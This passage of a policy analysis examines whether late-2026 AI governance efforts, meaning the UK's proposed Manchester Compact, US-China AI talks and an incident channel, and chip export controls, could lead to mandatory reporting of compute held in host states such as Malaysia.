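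### The Manchester Compact and the US-China talks

Governments began discussing limits on advanced AI much more seriously in late 2026, but no current negotiation is publicly known to include a duty to report compute. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: that people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong; that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and that AI serves the public good and is kept from bad actors.

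The duties in this list fall on developers. A state such as Malaysia, which has many data centers but no leading developer, could endorse all four aims without collecting any data on who rents its chips. The Compact could still become a starting point for compute reporting, since the independent checks would be more reliable if the experts knew where each developer had trained its models. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. A compute-reporting standard could be added then, although nothing in the British announcement indicates that one is planned.

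Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can take the lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. In September the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a further round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The incident channel could carry a warning about an unreported cluster in a third country, but neither side has promised to use it that way.

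Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A promise about military decisions does not require either country to disclose how many chips it has.

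BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington is already using chips as leverage, but its aim is to keep them from a rival rather than to bring host states into a shared reporting system. If the two governments agreed on reporting, they would have to decide whether a host could earn access to American chips while renting some of them to Chinese companies. The current American rule allows such rentals only under license, so a host such as Malaysia might have to give up some of its main customers to get the chips, even if its reports were accurate.
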